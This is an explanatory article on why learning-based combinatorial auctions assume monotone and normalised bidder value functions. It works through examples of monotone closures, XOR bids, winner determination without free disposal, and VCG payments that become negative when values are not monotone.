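# Monotone and normalised value functions in learning-based combinatorial auctions: why they are assumed and what fails without them

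## Bundles, value functions and the two assumptions

A combinatorial auction sells several different items at once and accepts bids on combinations of them. Governments use the format mainly for radio spectrum licences. Sellers have also used it for airport slots, television advertising time and the right to build offshore wind farms. Bids on combinations matter because an item's value to a bidder can depend on which other items the bidder wins. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, describe a diner who would pay $40 for a steak dish and a fine wine together but only $10 for either alone. They also describe a shopper who would pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one, and still only $10 for both. In separate auctions, the diner would have to bid on the wine without knowing whether they would also win the steak.

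There are far too many combinations of items to ask bidders about them all. In recent designs, the auctioneer trains a model of each bidder's values from a few answers and uses the models to choose the next question. Designers usually constrain these models so that extra items never lower a value (monotonicity) and receiving nothing is worth zero (normalisation).

### The model of an auction

A combinatorial auction offers m indivisible items to n bidders. A bundle is any set of items that one bidder may receive, including the empty bundle ∅. We can write a bundle as a string of m binary digits, where digit j is 1 if the bundle contains item j and 0 if it doesn't. With three items, 101 is the bundle of items 1 and 3. There are therefore 2^m bundles.

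Bidder i has a value function vᵢ, which gives the money value the bidder attaches to each bundle. A bidder who receives bundle aᵢ and pays pᵢ has utility vᵢ(aᵢ) − pᵢ. Lehmann and colleagues point out that this notation already assumes two things. The first is that satisfaction can be measured in money, so each dollar paid always reduces utility by one dollar. The second is that bidders care only about their own bundle, which is false of a phone company that would pay to keep a licence away from a rival.

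An allocation gives one bundle to each bidder, and it is feasible if no item goes to two of them. Its total value is V(a) = Σᵢ vᵢ(aᵢ). Payments don't affect this total because the seller receives whatever the bidders pay. The efficient allocation a* is the feasible allocation with the highest total value, and finding the best feasible allocation for a given set of values is called the winner determination problem. The efficiency loss of an allocation a is 1 − V(a)/V(a*), the share of the achievable value that it misses. Spectrum auctions have a public mandate to keep this loss low, so researchers usually judge designs by efficiency loss rather than revenue. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks* that one percentage point of efficiency in an auction the size of Canada's 2014 spectrum sale is worth about $50 million.

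That Canadian sale had 98 items and therefore 2^98 bundles, roughly 3 × 10^29. A bidder who valued a billion bundles a second would need about ten trillion years to value them all. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019) report in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* that the rules allowed each bidder at most 500 bids and that several bidders hit the limit.

Identical licences reduce the number of bundles somewhat. With four copies of one licence, a bidder has five quantities to choose from, compared with sixteen subsets of four distinct licences. The number of bundles still grows exponentially with the number of distinct items. Nisan and Segal proved in 2006 that if value functions can take any form, a procedure that guarantees the efficient allocation needs, in the worst case, communication exponential in the number of items, however it chooses its questions. In practice,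 designers therefore give up the guarantee and aim for small efficiency losses in realistic cases. A designer with a few hundred answers per bidder has to fill in the values of all the other bundles by assumption or extrapolation.

### Monotonicity and normalisation

For a value function v, the two assumptions are:

- **Monotonicity:** if A ⊆ B, then v(A) ≤ v(B).
- **Normalisation:** v(∅) = 0.

Together, normalisation and monotonicity rule out negative values. The empty bundle is a subset of every bundle A, so 0 = v(∅) ≤ v(A). Monotonicity also implies that no bundle is worth more than the set of all items.

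Neither assumption implies the other. A bidder who values every bundle at 5, including the empty one, has a monotone value function that is not normalised. A bidder with v(∅) = 0 who would pay 1 to avoid receiving some item has a normalised value function that is not monotone.

Monotonicity is easier to check one item at a time. The marginal value of item x to a bidder who already holds A is v(A ∪ {x}) − v(A), and a value function is monotone exactly when no marginal value is negative. This condition is weak, since an item may add nothing and its marginal value may rise or fall as the rest of the bundle grows.

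Papers differ in how they treat the two assumptions. Lehmann and colleagues include both in the definition of a valuation and call monotonicity "free disposal", reasoning that a bidder can discard an unwanted item at no cost. In *Lectures on Combinatorial Auctions* (2008), Roughgarden calls v(∅) = 0 "not an essential assumption" and sets out the classic Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction without monotonicity. Brero and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of values except normalisation, though their design can incorporate free disposal. Weissteiner and colleagues build their whole method around monotonicity and add normalisation "for ease of exposition". Monotonicity is therefore a claim about bidders that could be false, while normalisation looks at first more like a choice of the zero point from which values are measured.

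### A three-item example

Weissteiner and colleagues give a small value function that contains every kind of interaction between two items:

| Bundle | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Each item alone is worth 1. Items 1 and 2 are substitutes, like the two shirts, because together they are worth 1, less than the sum of their separate values. Items 1 and 3 are complements, like the steak and the wine, because together they are worth 3, more than that sum. Items 2 and 3 are independent because together they are worth 2, which equals the sum.

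The function is normalised. It is also monotone, because none of the twelve ways to add one item to a bundle has a negative marginal value. The marginal value is zero only when item 2 is added to a bundle containing only item 1, or item 1 to a bundle containing only item 2.

These labels describe pairs, and a third item can change how two items interact. Item 2 adds nothing for a bidder who holds only item 1, but it adds 1 for a bidder who holds items 1 and 3. Item 3 adds 1 on its own and 3 when added to the other two. The table satisfies monotonicity, but no list of single-item prices can reproduce it. Adding up the single-item values gives 3 for the full set instead of 4.

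### Two kinds of question

A value query asks "what is this bundle worth to you?" Asked about 101, the bidder in the table answers 3.

In a demand query, the bidder sees a price for each item and names the bundle they would buy. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 cost 1, 1.5 and 1. Bundle 101 costs 2 and leaves a utility of 1. The full set costs 3.5 and leaves 0.5, and no other bundle gives positive utility, so the bidder answers 101. This answer doesn't state any bundle's value, but it shows that 101 gives the bidder at least as much utility at these prices as any of the other seven bundles.

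Real auctions rely on demand queries. In the combinatorial clock auction, which brought in about $20 billion for governments between 2012 and 2014, the auctioneer posts a price for each item, asks every bidder for their preferred bundle and raises the prices of items that too many bidders want. In a supplementary round, bidders then name values for bundles they choose. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) argue that value queries put an unrealistic mental burden on bidders, which is why practitioners avoid them.

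Demand queries also have drawbacks. Each set of prices takes a round, and *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) notes that Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days. To answer correctly, a bidder must also search through every bundle. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which bidders looked only at a few bundles they had chosen beforehand, which reduced efficiency by 4% to 11%.

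### The loop of a learning-based auction

Brero and colleagues set out the loop that most later designs follow. In its value-query form it runs like this:

1. The auctioneer asks each bidder for the values of some randomly chosen bundles.
2. For each bidder, the auctioneer fits a learned value model, a function that predicts the bidder's value for every bundle from the answers so far.
3. The auctioneer solves the winner determination problem on the models, as if their predictions were the true values.
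4. Each bidder reports a value for the bundle that this predicted-best allocation would hand over. If the bidder has already valued that bundle, the auctioneer solves the problem again with the bidder's old bundles excluded.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the questions run out. Weissteiner and colleagues, for instance, allowed 100 per bidder, 40 of them random.

The auctioneer also runs steps 3 and 4 leaving out each bidder in turn, because each bidder's payment depends on what the others could have achieved without that bidder. Bidders may also report values for bundles the auctioneer didn't ask about.

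The auctioneer queries a whole allocation rather than the most informative bundle for each bidder. Bundles chosen separately would tend to overlap, and it could never award overlapping bundles together.

A model can be as simple as linear regression, which Brero and colleagues use as an example and which learns one number per item. If a bidder values the first of two items at 1 and the pair at 10, the regression predicts 9 for the second item. This prediction depends on normalisation, because it holds only if the model assigns zero to the empty bundle. If the formula included a free constant, the same two answers would be consistent with any prediction for the second item.

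Suppose a round has two invented bidders, Ana and Ben. Ana has the values in the table, while Ben values any bundle containing item 2 at 2 and every other bundle at 0. Ana has reported 1 for each single item, and Ben has reported 0 for item 1, 0 for item 3 and 2 for items 1 and 2 together. Using only these reports, the auctioneer's best allocation gives item 3 to Ana and the other two to Ben, for a total value of 3. Linear models estimate Ana's value for each item at 1 and Ben's value for item 2 at 2, so the predicted-best allocation gives items 1 and 3 to Ana and item 2 to Ben, for a predicted total of 4. The auctioneer asks the bidders about those bundles, and Ana reports 3 and Ben reports 2. The auctioneer can now award the efficient allocation, worth 5, which reduces the efficiency loss from 40% to zero.

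Ana's model was wrong about items 1 and 3, but the error did no harm because the auctioneer computes the final allocation and payments only from the bidders' reports, not from the models. In the value-query auction, bidders can win only bundles they have reported a value for. In auctions with demand queries, the bundle a bidder chooses enters the final calculation as a bid at its posted price. The newest designs also rely only on reports at this stage, including the auction in *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025), which combines both query types. A bad model does harm earlier, when the auctioneer uses it to choose its questions. If Ana's model had valued items 1 and 3 far too low, the auctioneer might never have asked about them.

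Later designs kept the loop but changed the learning model or the type of query. Brero and colleagues used support vector regression, which can capture interactions between pairs of items. In simulations of a Canadian-style auction with 98 items and 500 queries per bidder, their design reached 96.4% efficiency, against 94.2% for the clock auction, although the clock auction was slightly more efficient in one smaller setting. Subsequent designs used ordinary neural networks and then the monotone-value neural network (MVNN), whose restricted weights and activations ensure that it satisfies both assumptions whatever the data. Soumalias and colleagues adapted the loop to demand queries, using the models to choose the next prices instead of the next bundles.

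The latest work, by Paul Tosta and colleagues, replaces the bidder-by-bidder models with a single pricing policy trained in advance on simulated auctions. So far it covers only single-minded bidders like Ben, who want one particular bundle and value every bundle that contains it equally. Such value functions satisfy both assumptions by definition.

### Other meanings of "monotone" and "normalised"

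Auction theory uses "monotone" for at least two properties that have nothing to do with whether a bidder likes extra items.

The term "monotone" also applies to allocation rules. In a single-item auction, the rule is monotone if a winner who raises the bid still wins when all other bids stay the same. Bidders then have no reason to misstate their values, provided the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, warn against confusing this property with that of a neural network whose output rises with its inputs. Their network gives each bidder a priority score, and the highest score wins. The allocation rule can be monotone even if a winner's score falls as the bid rises, as long as that score remains the highest.

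Forcing the network itself to be monotone can cost the seller substantial revenue. In one example, two cases are equally likely: bidder 2's value is zero and bidder 1's is 1, or bidder 2's value is slightly above zero and bidder 1's is 0.5. A seller who charges bidder 1 his full value in each case earns 0.75 on average. If each bidder's score must rise with his own bid and fall with his rival's, bidder 1's price can never drop when bidder 2 bids more, and the seller earns barely more than 0.5.

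An auction is revenue monotone if the seller's revenue never falls when another bidder joins. *Revenue monotonicity in deterministic, dominant-strategy combinatorial auctions* (Rastegari, Condon and Leyton-Brown, 2011) repeats a well-known example in which this fails under VCG payments, which charge each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the other bidders' total value. One bidder values two goods together at $2 billion and wants them only as a pair. A second bidder values the first good alone at $2 billion, and a third values the other good alone at $2 billion. The two single-good bidders win. Each pays nothing, because the other bidders' total value is $2 billion whether or not that winner takes part, so the seller collects nothing. If one of the winners leaves, revenue rises to $2 billion. All three value functions are monotone and normalised, so these assumptions do not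 guarantee revenue monotonicity.

In machine learning, "normalised" can also mean rescaled. Weissteiner and colleagues scale the reported values to between 0 and 1 before training an MVNN and to between 0 and 500 before training a plain network, because each kind of network learns better that way. Soumalias and colleagues add a "linear normalization layer", which divides the number of copies in a bundle by the number on sale, so that two licences out of four enter the network as 0.5. Both are changes of units. If the empty bundle has a value of 0, dividing every value by the same positive number leaves it at 0, and if it has a value of 5, the result is still above 0. This kind of rescaling therefore doesn't change whether a value function is normalised in the economic sense.

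## Why more items are assumed never to hurt, and nothing to be worth zero

The usual argument for monotonicity starts from what a bidder can do with an item after winning it. Suppose a bar owner bids for a pool table (item 1), a set of microphones (item 2) and a piano (item 3) from a closed hotel. The piano would let her put on live music if she also had the microphones, but without them it would mostly take up floor space. The first row of values below shows what each bundle is worth to her, in hundreds of dollars, if she has to keep everything she wins.

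| Bundle | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must keep everything | 0 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Can discard at no cost | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first row isn't monotone, because adding the piano to the pool table lowers the value from 4 to 2. Suppose she can have any item taken away at no cost. If she wins the pool table and the piano, she can keep both (worth 2), only the pool table (4), only the piano (−2) or neither (0). She keeps only the pool table, so the bundle is worth 4. Likewise, the second row lists each bundle at the value of the best part she could keep.

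The second row has to be monotone because of free disposal. An extra item can't make the bidder worse off, since she can always discard it and do what she would have done without it.

The argument works only if the bidder herself can discard items. Sellers can often leave unwanted items unsold. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026), for example, lets the seller keep any of the goods. If the auctioneer knows to hold back the piano, the bar owner doesn't have to take it. But if all three lots arrive together and she can't get rid of any, they are still worth only 5 to her.

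Discarding must also cost nothing, though a small cost violates monotonicity only slightly. Suppose the bidder chooses which items in a bundle to keep and pays c to remove each of the others. Adding an item can then lower the bundle's value by at most c, because she could pay c to remove it. With a removal cost of $50, the pool table and piano together are worth 3.5 to the bar owner and the pool table alone is worth 4, so monotonicity fails by 0.5 instead of 2.

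Free disposal by bidders is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. A bidder who likes every item has monotone values even if she cannot discard any of them.

### The monotone closure

The second row of the table is the monotone closure of the first. For any value function v, the closure v̄ gives each bundle the value of the best bundle contained in it:

v̄(S) = max over T ⊆ S of v(T)

The closure is never below v, because S is a subset of itself and the maximum therefore includes v(S). It is also monotone, because if A ⊆ B, then every subset of A is a subset of B, so the maximum for B includes every value considered for A.

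The function v̄ is also the smallest monotone function that is nowhere below v. Let w be any monotone function with w(T) ≥ v(T) for every bundle T. If T ⊆ S, then w(S) ≥ w(T) ≥ v(T), where the first inequality holds because w is monotone. So w(S) is at least the maximum of v(T) over all T ⊆ S, which is v̄(S).

In the bar owner's case, the closure changes three of the eight values: the piano alone rises from −2 to 0, the pool table and piano from 2 to 4, and the full set from 5 to 6. Any monotone function with values at or above those in the first row must have at least these new values for the three sets. For instance, the pool table and piano can't be worth less than the 4 she gets from the pool table alone.

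By this definition, a value function is monotone exactly when it equals its own closure, that is, when the bidder never gains by discarding items. The closure does not change the value of the empty bundle, because the empty bundle has no other subsets. So if v(∅) = 0, then v̄ is also normalised, and it has no negative values even if v does.

Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, use the k-satiation, which is similar to the closure. It gives each bundle the value of its best subset of at most k items, which suits a bidder who has room for only k items. If the bar owner had room for only one item, the pool table and microphones together would be worth 4 to her instead of 6. The same proof shows that the k-satiation is monotone.

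The closure also affects how a bidder should answer a value query. Suppose a bar owner who can discard the piano is asked what the pool table and piano are worth together. She should answer 4, the value of the pool table alone. If she imagines keeping both and answers 2, her reports won't be monotone even though her true values are.

### How XOR bids build the closure in

Auction designers relied on the closure before anyone trained neural networks on bidders' answers. They used bidding languages, which turn a short list of bids into a value for every bundle. Nisan compared six of them in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* (2000).

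Their building block is the atomic bid, which names a bundle and a price. Nisan interprets it as an offer of that price for every bundle that contains the named one, and zero for every other bundle. This rule already includes free disposal by the bidder, since an offer of 4 for the pool table also counts as an offer of 4 for the pool table and piano.

An XOR bid is a list of atomic bids of which the bidder will accept at most one ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"). If the list offers price pⱼ for bundle Sⱼ, the value of any bundle S is

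v(S) = max of pⱼ over all j with Sⱼ ⊆ S, or 0 if S contains no listed bundle.

In *The Winner Determination Problem*, Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm derive this rule from free disposal. The rule assigns each listed bundle its price and every other bundle zero, then takes the monotone closure of those values.

The bar owner can describe the whole second row of the table with four bids: 4 for the pool table, 3 for the microphones, 6 for those two together, and 5 for the microphones and piano. The pool table and piano together are worth 4, because the only listed bundle they contain is the pool table. The full set contains all four listed bundles, so it is worth the highest of the four bids, 6. The piano alone contains none of them, so it is worth zero.

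Assuming that more items never hurt can greatly shorten the list of bids a bidder must submit. A phone company that wants any one of 98 licences, and has no use for a second, can define its value for all 2^98 bundles with 98 bids. In general, a bidder has to list a bundle only if it is worth strictly more than every smaller bundle inside it. In the worst case, every item adds value regardless of what else the bidder holds, so the bidder must list every non-empty bundle. Nisan uses this case to show that XOR bids can require exponentially long lists.

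That bidder would do better with OR bids, where the bidder is willing to win any number of non-overlapping bids and pay the sum of their prices. One bid per item is then enough. But OR bids can't express substitutes. If the bar owner offered 4 for the pool table and 3 for the microphones as OR bids, she would be offering 7 for a pair that is worth 6 to her.

Nisan points out that XOR bids can express every monotone and normalised value function. In principle, the bidder could list every non-empty bundle at its true value, and monotonicity would ensure that no bundle was priced below a smaller one inside it. If the prices on non-empty bundles are positive, XOR bids can't express any other value function. Suppose the bar owner can't discard the piano and tries to report that the full set is worth only $500. That bid has no effect, because the full set contains the pool table and microphones,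 for which she has offered $600. Nisan treats a bid as a commitment to pay up to the stated value, so she could owe $600 for lots worth $500 to her.

Learning-based auctions make less use of monotonicity when inferring bids. In the design of Brero and colleagues, bidders can win only bundles they have valued, so a report of 4 for the pool table is not also a bid for the pool table and piano. Soumalias and colleagues, in their auction with both query types, assume that bidders' values are monotone and train monotone models, but they don't use monotonicity to calculate what a bidder's answers imply about a bundle's value. If the bidder hasn't valued the bundle directly, they use the highest total price at which the bidder chose exactly that bundle, or zero if the bidder never chose it. The assumption therefore influences the auctioneer's questions but never creates a bid that the bidder didn't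 make. This approach loses little when the seller can keep the leftover items.

### Two claims in "nothing is worth zero"

Normalisation combines a choice of zero with a claim about rivals.

The choice of zero is a convention. Suppose a phone company will earn $50 million if it wins no new licences, $58 million if it wins licence A, and $65 million if it wins A and B. Subtracting 50 from each figure gives values of 0, 8 and 15. Because utility is value minus payment, this shift doesn't change any comparison. If A costs $6 million, buying it leaves the company $2 million better off than buying nothing on either scale. Gul and Stacchetti make the same assumption about utility, so they can set the value of the empty bundle to zero "without loss of generality". A bundle's value is then the most a bidder would pay to have it instead of nothing, which is zero by definition for the empty bundle.

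Changing the zero point shifts the value of every bundle by the same amount. A model that predicts 5 for the empty bundle and the correct value for all the others underestimates by 5 how much better each of them is than nothing.

The percentage efficiency loss, a common measure, does depend on the convention that winning nothing is worth zero. In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, the auctioneer's first allocation was worth 3 and the efficient one was worth 5, a loss of 40%. If we added 5 to all of Ana's values, including her value for winning nothing, the totals would be 8 and 10 and the loss would be 20%. The efficient allocation and the absolute loss of 2 would stay the same. Efficiency percentages are therefore comparable only if everyone sets the value of winning nothing to zero.

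Setting the value of winning nothing to zero assumes that this outcome is worth the same to a bidder whatever the other bidders receive. Suppose a phone company would lose $30 million of its existing business if a competitor won a licence. If the licence stays unsold, the company wins nothing and its position doesn't change, so we can value that outcome at 0. If the competitor wins the licence, the company also wins nothing, but the outcome is worth −$30 million. Moving the zero point shifts both values by the same amount, so they still differ by $30 million and can't both be zero.

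The assumption that a company doesn't care what its rivals win can be false, whereas setting the value of winning nothing to zero only chooses where to measure values from. Suppose a company would pay up to $20 million for a licence that would otherwise stay unsold, and up to $50 million if it would otherwise go to a competitor. The $30 million gap would show up in the company's bids whatever zero point is chosen. A value query for the licence therefore has no single correct answer unless the auctioneer specifies what happens to the licence if the company loses.

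Auction theorists usually state separately the assumption of "no externalities", which means that a bidder's value does not depend on what rivals receive. Nisan lists it as a condition on bidders, while Lehmann and colleagues treat it as implicit in the notation vᵢ(aᵢ). With that notation, each bidder's value for winning nothing is already a constant, and v(∅) = 0 only sets that constant to zero, which is why many researchers treat normalisation as harmless.

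*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* also describes the seller's value for keeping the goods as "normalised to zero", which is a real assumption if the seller has a use for unsold items. If a government could sell an unsold licence next year for 2, we could set its value for keeping the licence to zero by subtracting 2 from each bidder's value for every bundle that includes the licence. But a bidder who gains only 1 from the licence would then have a marginal value of −1 for it, and the adjusted values would no longer be monotone.

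### The reasons that researchers give

Early papers gave few reasons for either assumption. In 1999, Gul and Stacchetti assumed monotonicity only in the theorems that needed it. They separately assumed free disposal for the economy as a whole, meaning that some objects may go to nobody. In their equilibrium, any unallocated objects have a price of zero, so a consumer with monotone values can take them all without becoming worse off.

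A year later, Nisan required every bidder's value function to be monotone and normalised. He explains free disposal as "Items have non-negative value", which restates monotonicity in terms of marginal values without justifying it. He gives no reason for normalisation. Lehmann and colleagues repeated both conditions almost word for word in 2002. In their chapter on winner determination, Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm call free disposal a "common assumption" and set the empty bundle's value to zero "for notational convenience".

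Auction theorists still use the assumptions in this form. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (2026) states both without justifying them, but monotonicity has a clear mathematical use there. The paper studies XOS value functions. Each can be described by a collection of price lists, with one price per item on each list, and a bundle is worth its highest total price on any list. If values are monotone, none of these prices has to be negative. Suppose the list that determines a bundle's value gave one of its items a negative price. Removing that item would raise the total on the same list, so the smaller bundle would be worth more than the larger one, which monotonicity rules out. If an item outside the bundle has a negative price on that list, we can replace the price with zero.

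Researchers who train models on bidders' answers have a stronger reason to assume monotonicity, because it limits what a bidder's values can be for bundles the auctioneer hasn't asked about. Weissteiner and colleagues argue that earlier learning-based designs performed worse because they ignored monotonicity, particularly since an auctioneer gets so few answers from each bidder. They also find the assumption plausible because in many auctions bidders can freely dispose of unwanted items, and students can drop unwanted courses. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) cites the drop/add period a few days before classes begin, when students can remove courses from their schedules.

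These arguments concern particular markets, and "many" leaves room for exceptions, such as licences with costly obligations. Weissteiner and colleagues also state monotonicity as a property of the values bidders report, but free disposal only makes true values monotone, and bidders needn't report truthfully. Later papers often omit the argument. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022) summarises monotonicity as "additional items increase value", which is slightly too strong, since an extra item may add nothing. Soumalias and colleagues simply assume that adding items never lowers a bundle's value and that the empty bundle is worth zero.

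Weissteiner and colleagues adopt normalisation only for convenience, without the kind of argument they give for monotonicity. A designer can instead set the empty bundle's value to another fixed number or let the model learn it from the data.

Whether a learned constant helps depends on how bidders report their values. If the phone company reports its total earnings of 50, 58 and 65, the model needs a constant of 50, so it makes sense to learn it. If the company reports what each bundle is worth compared with winning nothing, the correct constant is zero. The empty bundle is then the only one whose value the auctioneer knows without asking, and learning the constant wastes that information. A learned constant also can't help with a bidder who cares what rivals win. The model's only input is the bidder's own bundle, so it predicts the same value for winning nothing whether the licence stays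 unsold or goes to the competitor.

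## Choosing winners, setting payments and finding prices

Once an auctioneer has a value function for each bidder, from a bid list or a learned model, it computes the allocation with the highest total value and each winner's payment. In a clock auction, it also looks for prices at which every item sells. Textbook treatments usually assume free disposal, but most of the arguments use only the seller's right to leave items unsold. Monotone values start to matter when the seller lacks that right.

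### When the seller may keep items

If items may stay unsold, the highest total value of any allocation is the same whether the auctioneer uses the bidders' value functions v or their monotone closures v̄. In symbols, W(v̄) = W(v), where W denotes this highest total.

The closure is never below the original function, so W(v̄) ≥ W(v). For the other direction, take an allocation a that maximises total value under the closures. By the definition of the closure, each bundle aᵢ contains some part Tᵢ with vᵢ(Tᵢ) = v̄ᵢ(aᵢ). These parts don't overlap, because the bundles don't, so the seller can hand out only the parts and keep everything else. This allocation has total value W(v̄) under the original functions, so W(v) ≥ W(v̄).

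Suppose a music teacher joins the bar owner, who must keep whatever she wins, as a bidder at the hotel sale. The microphones are worth 4 to him (in hundreds of dollars), and storing the pool table or the piano would cost him 1 each. The best allocation gives her the pool table and him the microphones and leaves the piano with the hotel, for a total value of 8. If we replace both value functions by their closures, the maximum is still 8.

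The closures do hide which items a bidder would rather not have. Under them, the bar owner values the pool table alone at 4 and the pool table with the piano at 4, so the two allocations look equally good. If the auctioneer delivered both items, the true total value would fall to 6. Either the auctioneer must remove unwanted items before delivery, or the bidder must discard them afterwards.

In their chapter on winner determination, Lehmann and colleagues formulate the problem as an integer program. A variable xᵢ(S) equals 1 if bidder i gets bundle S and 0 otherwise, and the program maximises the sum of vᵢ(S)xᵢ(S). Each bidder may get at most one bundle, and each item may go to at most one bidder, so the seller can keep some items. With XOR bids, the program needs variables only for the bundles each bidder lists, because the seller can always award a listed bundle instead of a larger one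 that contains it and keep the rest.

With OR bids, the auctioneer can also discard a bid if another bid offers at least as much money for only some of the same items. For example, an offer of 2.5 for the microphones and piano can't improve on another bidder's offer of 3 for the microphones alone.

Sandholm (2002), in *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions*, allows the same freedom by giving a price of zero to any bundle that nobody bid for. According to a footnote, the zero corresponds to the auctioneer keeping items or to free disposal. Dynamic programming, an older method, uses this zero as it works up from small sets of items to large ones. The best revenue from a set is either the highest single bid for it or the best combined revenue from two parts of it, and items that nobody wants are treated as sets sold for zero. The running time grows as 3^m for m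 items, and Sandholm put the practical limit at about 20 to 30 items.

### When every item must go to someone

Some sellers can't keep unsold items. A family may have to empty a house by a fixed date, and a hospital has to give every shift to somebody. The integer program must then assign each item to exactly one bidder, rather than at most one.

With monotone values, having to allocate every item doesn't lower the total value. The auctioneer can take the best allocation with unsold items and give the leftovers to any bidder, whose value can't fall. The bar owner and the teacher don't have monotone values, so the total drops. One of them has to take the piano, and the best option is to add it to the teacher's microphones, for a total of 7. Under the closures, the total is still 8 whichever bidder gets the piano. If the auctioneer chose the bar owner, the actual total would be 6.

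A seller who must place every item may also have no solution. Suppose three bidders each offer 10 for a different pair out of three items and refuse anything else. A seller who can keep items sells one pair for 10, but one who must place all three has no feasible allocation, because any two pairs overlap and no bidder will take the item left over from a single pair.

Finding the best allocation is already hard when items may stay unsold. Lehmann and colleagues show that deciding whether revenue can reach a given target is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This holds even if every bidder submits a single bid of 1 and every item appears in exactly two bids. But a feasible allocation always exists in that problem, because the seller can refuse every bid.

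Sandholm, Suri, Gilpin and Levine (2002), in *Winner Determination in Combinatorial Auction Generalizations*, proved that without free disposal even finding a feasible set of winning bids is NP-complete. In an ordinary auction, the task is the exact cover problem: choose from a list of sets so that every item is in exactly one chosen set. Their result also covers two other kinds of market:

- In a **reverse auction**, a buyer wants a set of items and suppliers offer bundles. A buyer who can discard spare copies could accept every offer and be sure of getting everything on sale, and fast methods can find a purchase whose cost is within a known factor of the cheapest. A buyer who can't take spares again faces exact cover.
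- In an **exchange**, participants both buy and sell. Rejecting every offer is always feasible, so the hard question is whether any trade balances. If one seller offers all the items as a single lot and the buyers bid for parts of it, this is exact cover once more.

If suppliers in a reverse auction submit XOR bids, the buyer can no longer accept every offer, and Sandholm, Suri and their co-authors proved that finding a feasible purchase is NP-complete even with free disposal. In their experiments, markets with free disposal still tended to be easier to solve than markets without it.

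Finding a feasible allocation is hard when bidders refuse every bundle they haven't listed. If bidders can discard items, a bid for one bundle is also a bid for every larger one, so the auctioneer can reach a feasible allocation by giving all the items to any one bidder. Learned value models avoid the feasibility problem differently, by predicting a value for every bundle, including ones the bidder would hate to receive. The auctioneer then relies on the model's estimates of how bad those bundles are, but a monotone model can't represent a bundle losing value when items are added.

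When the number of items is small, the lack of free disposal adds no difficulty. The dynamic program just has to give any set that nobody bid for a price of minus infinity instead of zero.

### VCG payments

Let W be the total value of the best allocation a*, and let W₋ᵢ be the best total that the other bidders could reach if bidder i received nothing. The VCG payment is what bidder i's presence costs the others:

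pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ(a*ᵢ))

The term in brackets is the total value the other bidders get in a*. As Lehmann and colleagues note, the auctioneer can find all payments by solving the winner determination problem once with all bidders and once without each bidder in turn.

Bidder i's utility, which is its value minus its payment, equals W − W₋ᵢ. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, use this identity to explain why bidders report truthfully. A bidder's report can't change W₋ᵢ, so the bidder gains only by raising the sum of its own true value and the others' reported values for the chosen allocation. The auctioneer already maximises that sum when the bidder is truthful. This argument holds for value functions of any shape.

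**Bidders don't lose by taking part.** Suppose that when bidder i is present, the auctioneer can still choose the allocation behind W₋ᵢ and give bidder i the empty bundle. Suppose also that bidder i values this outcome at zero, whatever the rivals win. Its total value is then W₋ᵢ. Since W is the maximum total value, W ≥ W₋ᵢ, so bidder i's utility is at least zero.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Individual Rationality and Budget Balance in VCG*, state the theorem that two conditions together protect every participant from a loss. The first, which the lecture slides *The VCG Mechanism* call "choice-set monotonicity", is that removing a participant never adds to the possible outcomes. It concerns which allocations are possible, not whether participants want extra items. The second is "no negative externalities". In their example, a market for a single share of stock, a newcomer makes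 new trades possible without blocking any old ones, and nobody minds trades between other people.

**Payments are not negative.** If bidder i leaves and the items in a*ᵢ are allowed to stay unsold, the other bidders can keep what they had in a*, so W₋ᵢ is at least W − vᵢ(a*ᵢ). Bidder i pays the difference, which is therefore at least zero.

Neither derivation uses monotone values, as the hotel sale confirms. When the hotel may keep the piano, the bar owner wins the pool table and pays nothing, because the teacher gets 4 whether or not she takes part. The teacher pays 2, because the bar owner would get 6 without him and gets 4 with him. After payments, she gains 4 and he gains 2, although neither has monotone values. As long as the auctioneer trims the bundles, the closures would give the same payments, since they leave W and W₋ᵢ unchanged.

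Monotone values can replace the assumption that the seller may keep items. If every item must be allocated, the remaining bidders have to take the items bidder i would have received. With monotone values, these extra items can't lower their values, so bidder i's payment is still non-negative.

If values aren't monotone and the seller can't keep items, payments can be negative. Suppose the seller must assign one item, a contaminated piece of land, which is worth −2 to bidder 1 and −5 to bidder 2. The best allocation gives it to bidder 1, for a total value of −2. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have to take it, so the best total value would be W₋₁ = −5. Bidder 2 gets zero value in the chosen allocation, so bidder 1's payment is −5 − 0 = −5. Bidder 1 therefore receives 5 and is 3 better off. Bidder 2 pays nothing, so the seller loses 5.

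A different payment rule couldn't remove the deficit without leaving a bidder with negative utility. The bidders' utilities and the seller's revenue always sum to the total value, which here is −2, so if neither bidder has negative utility, the seller must lose at least 2.

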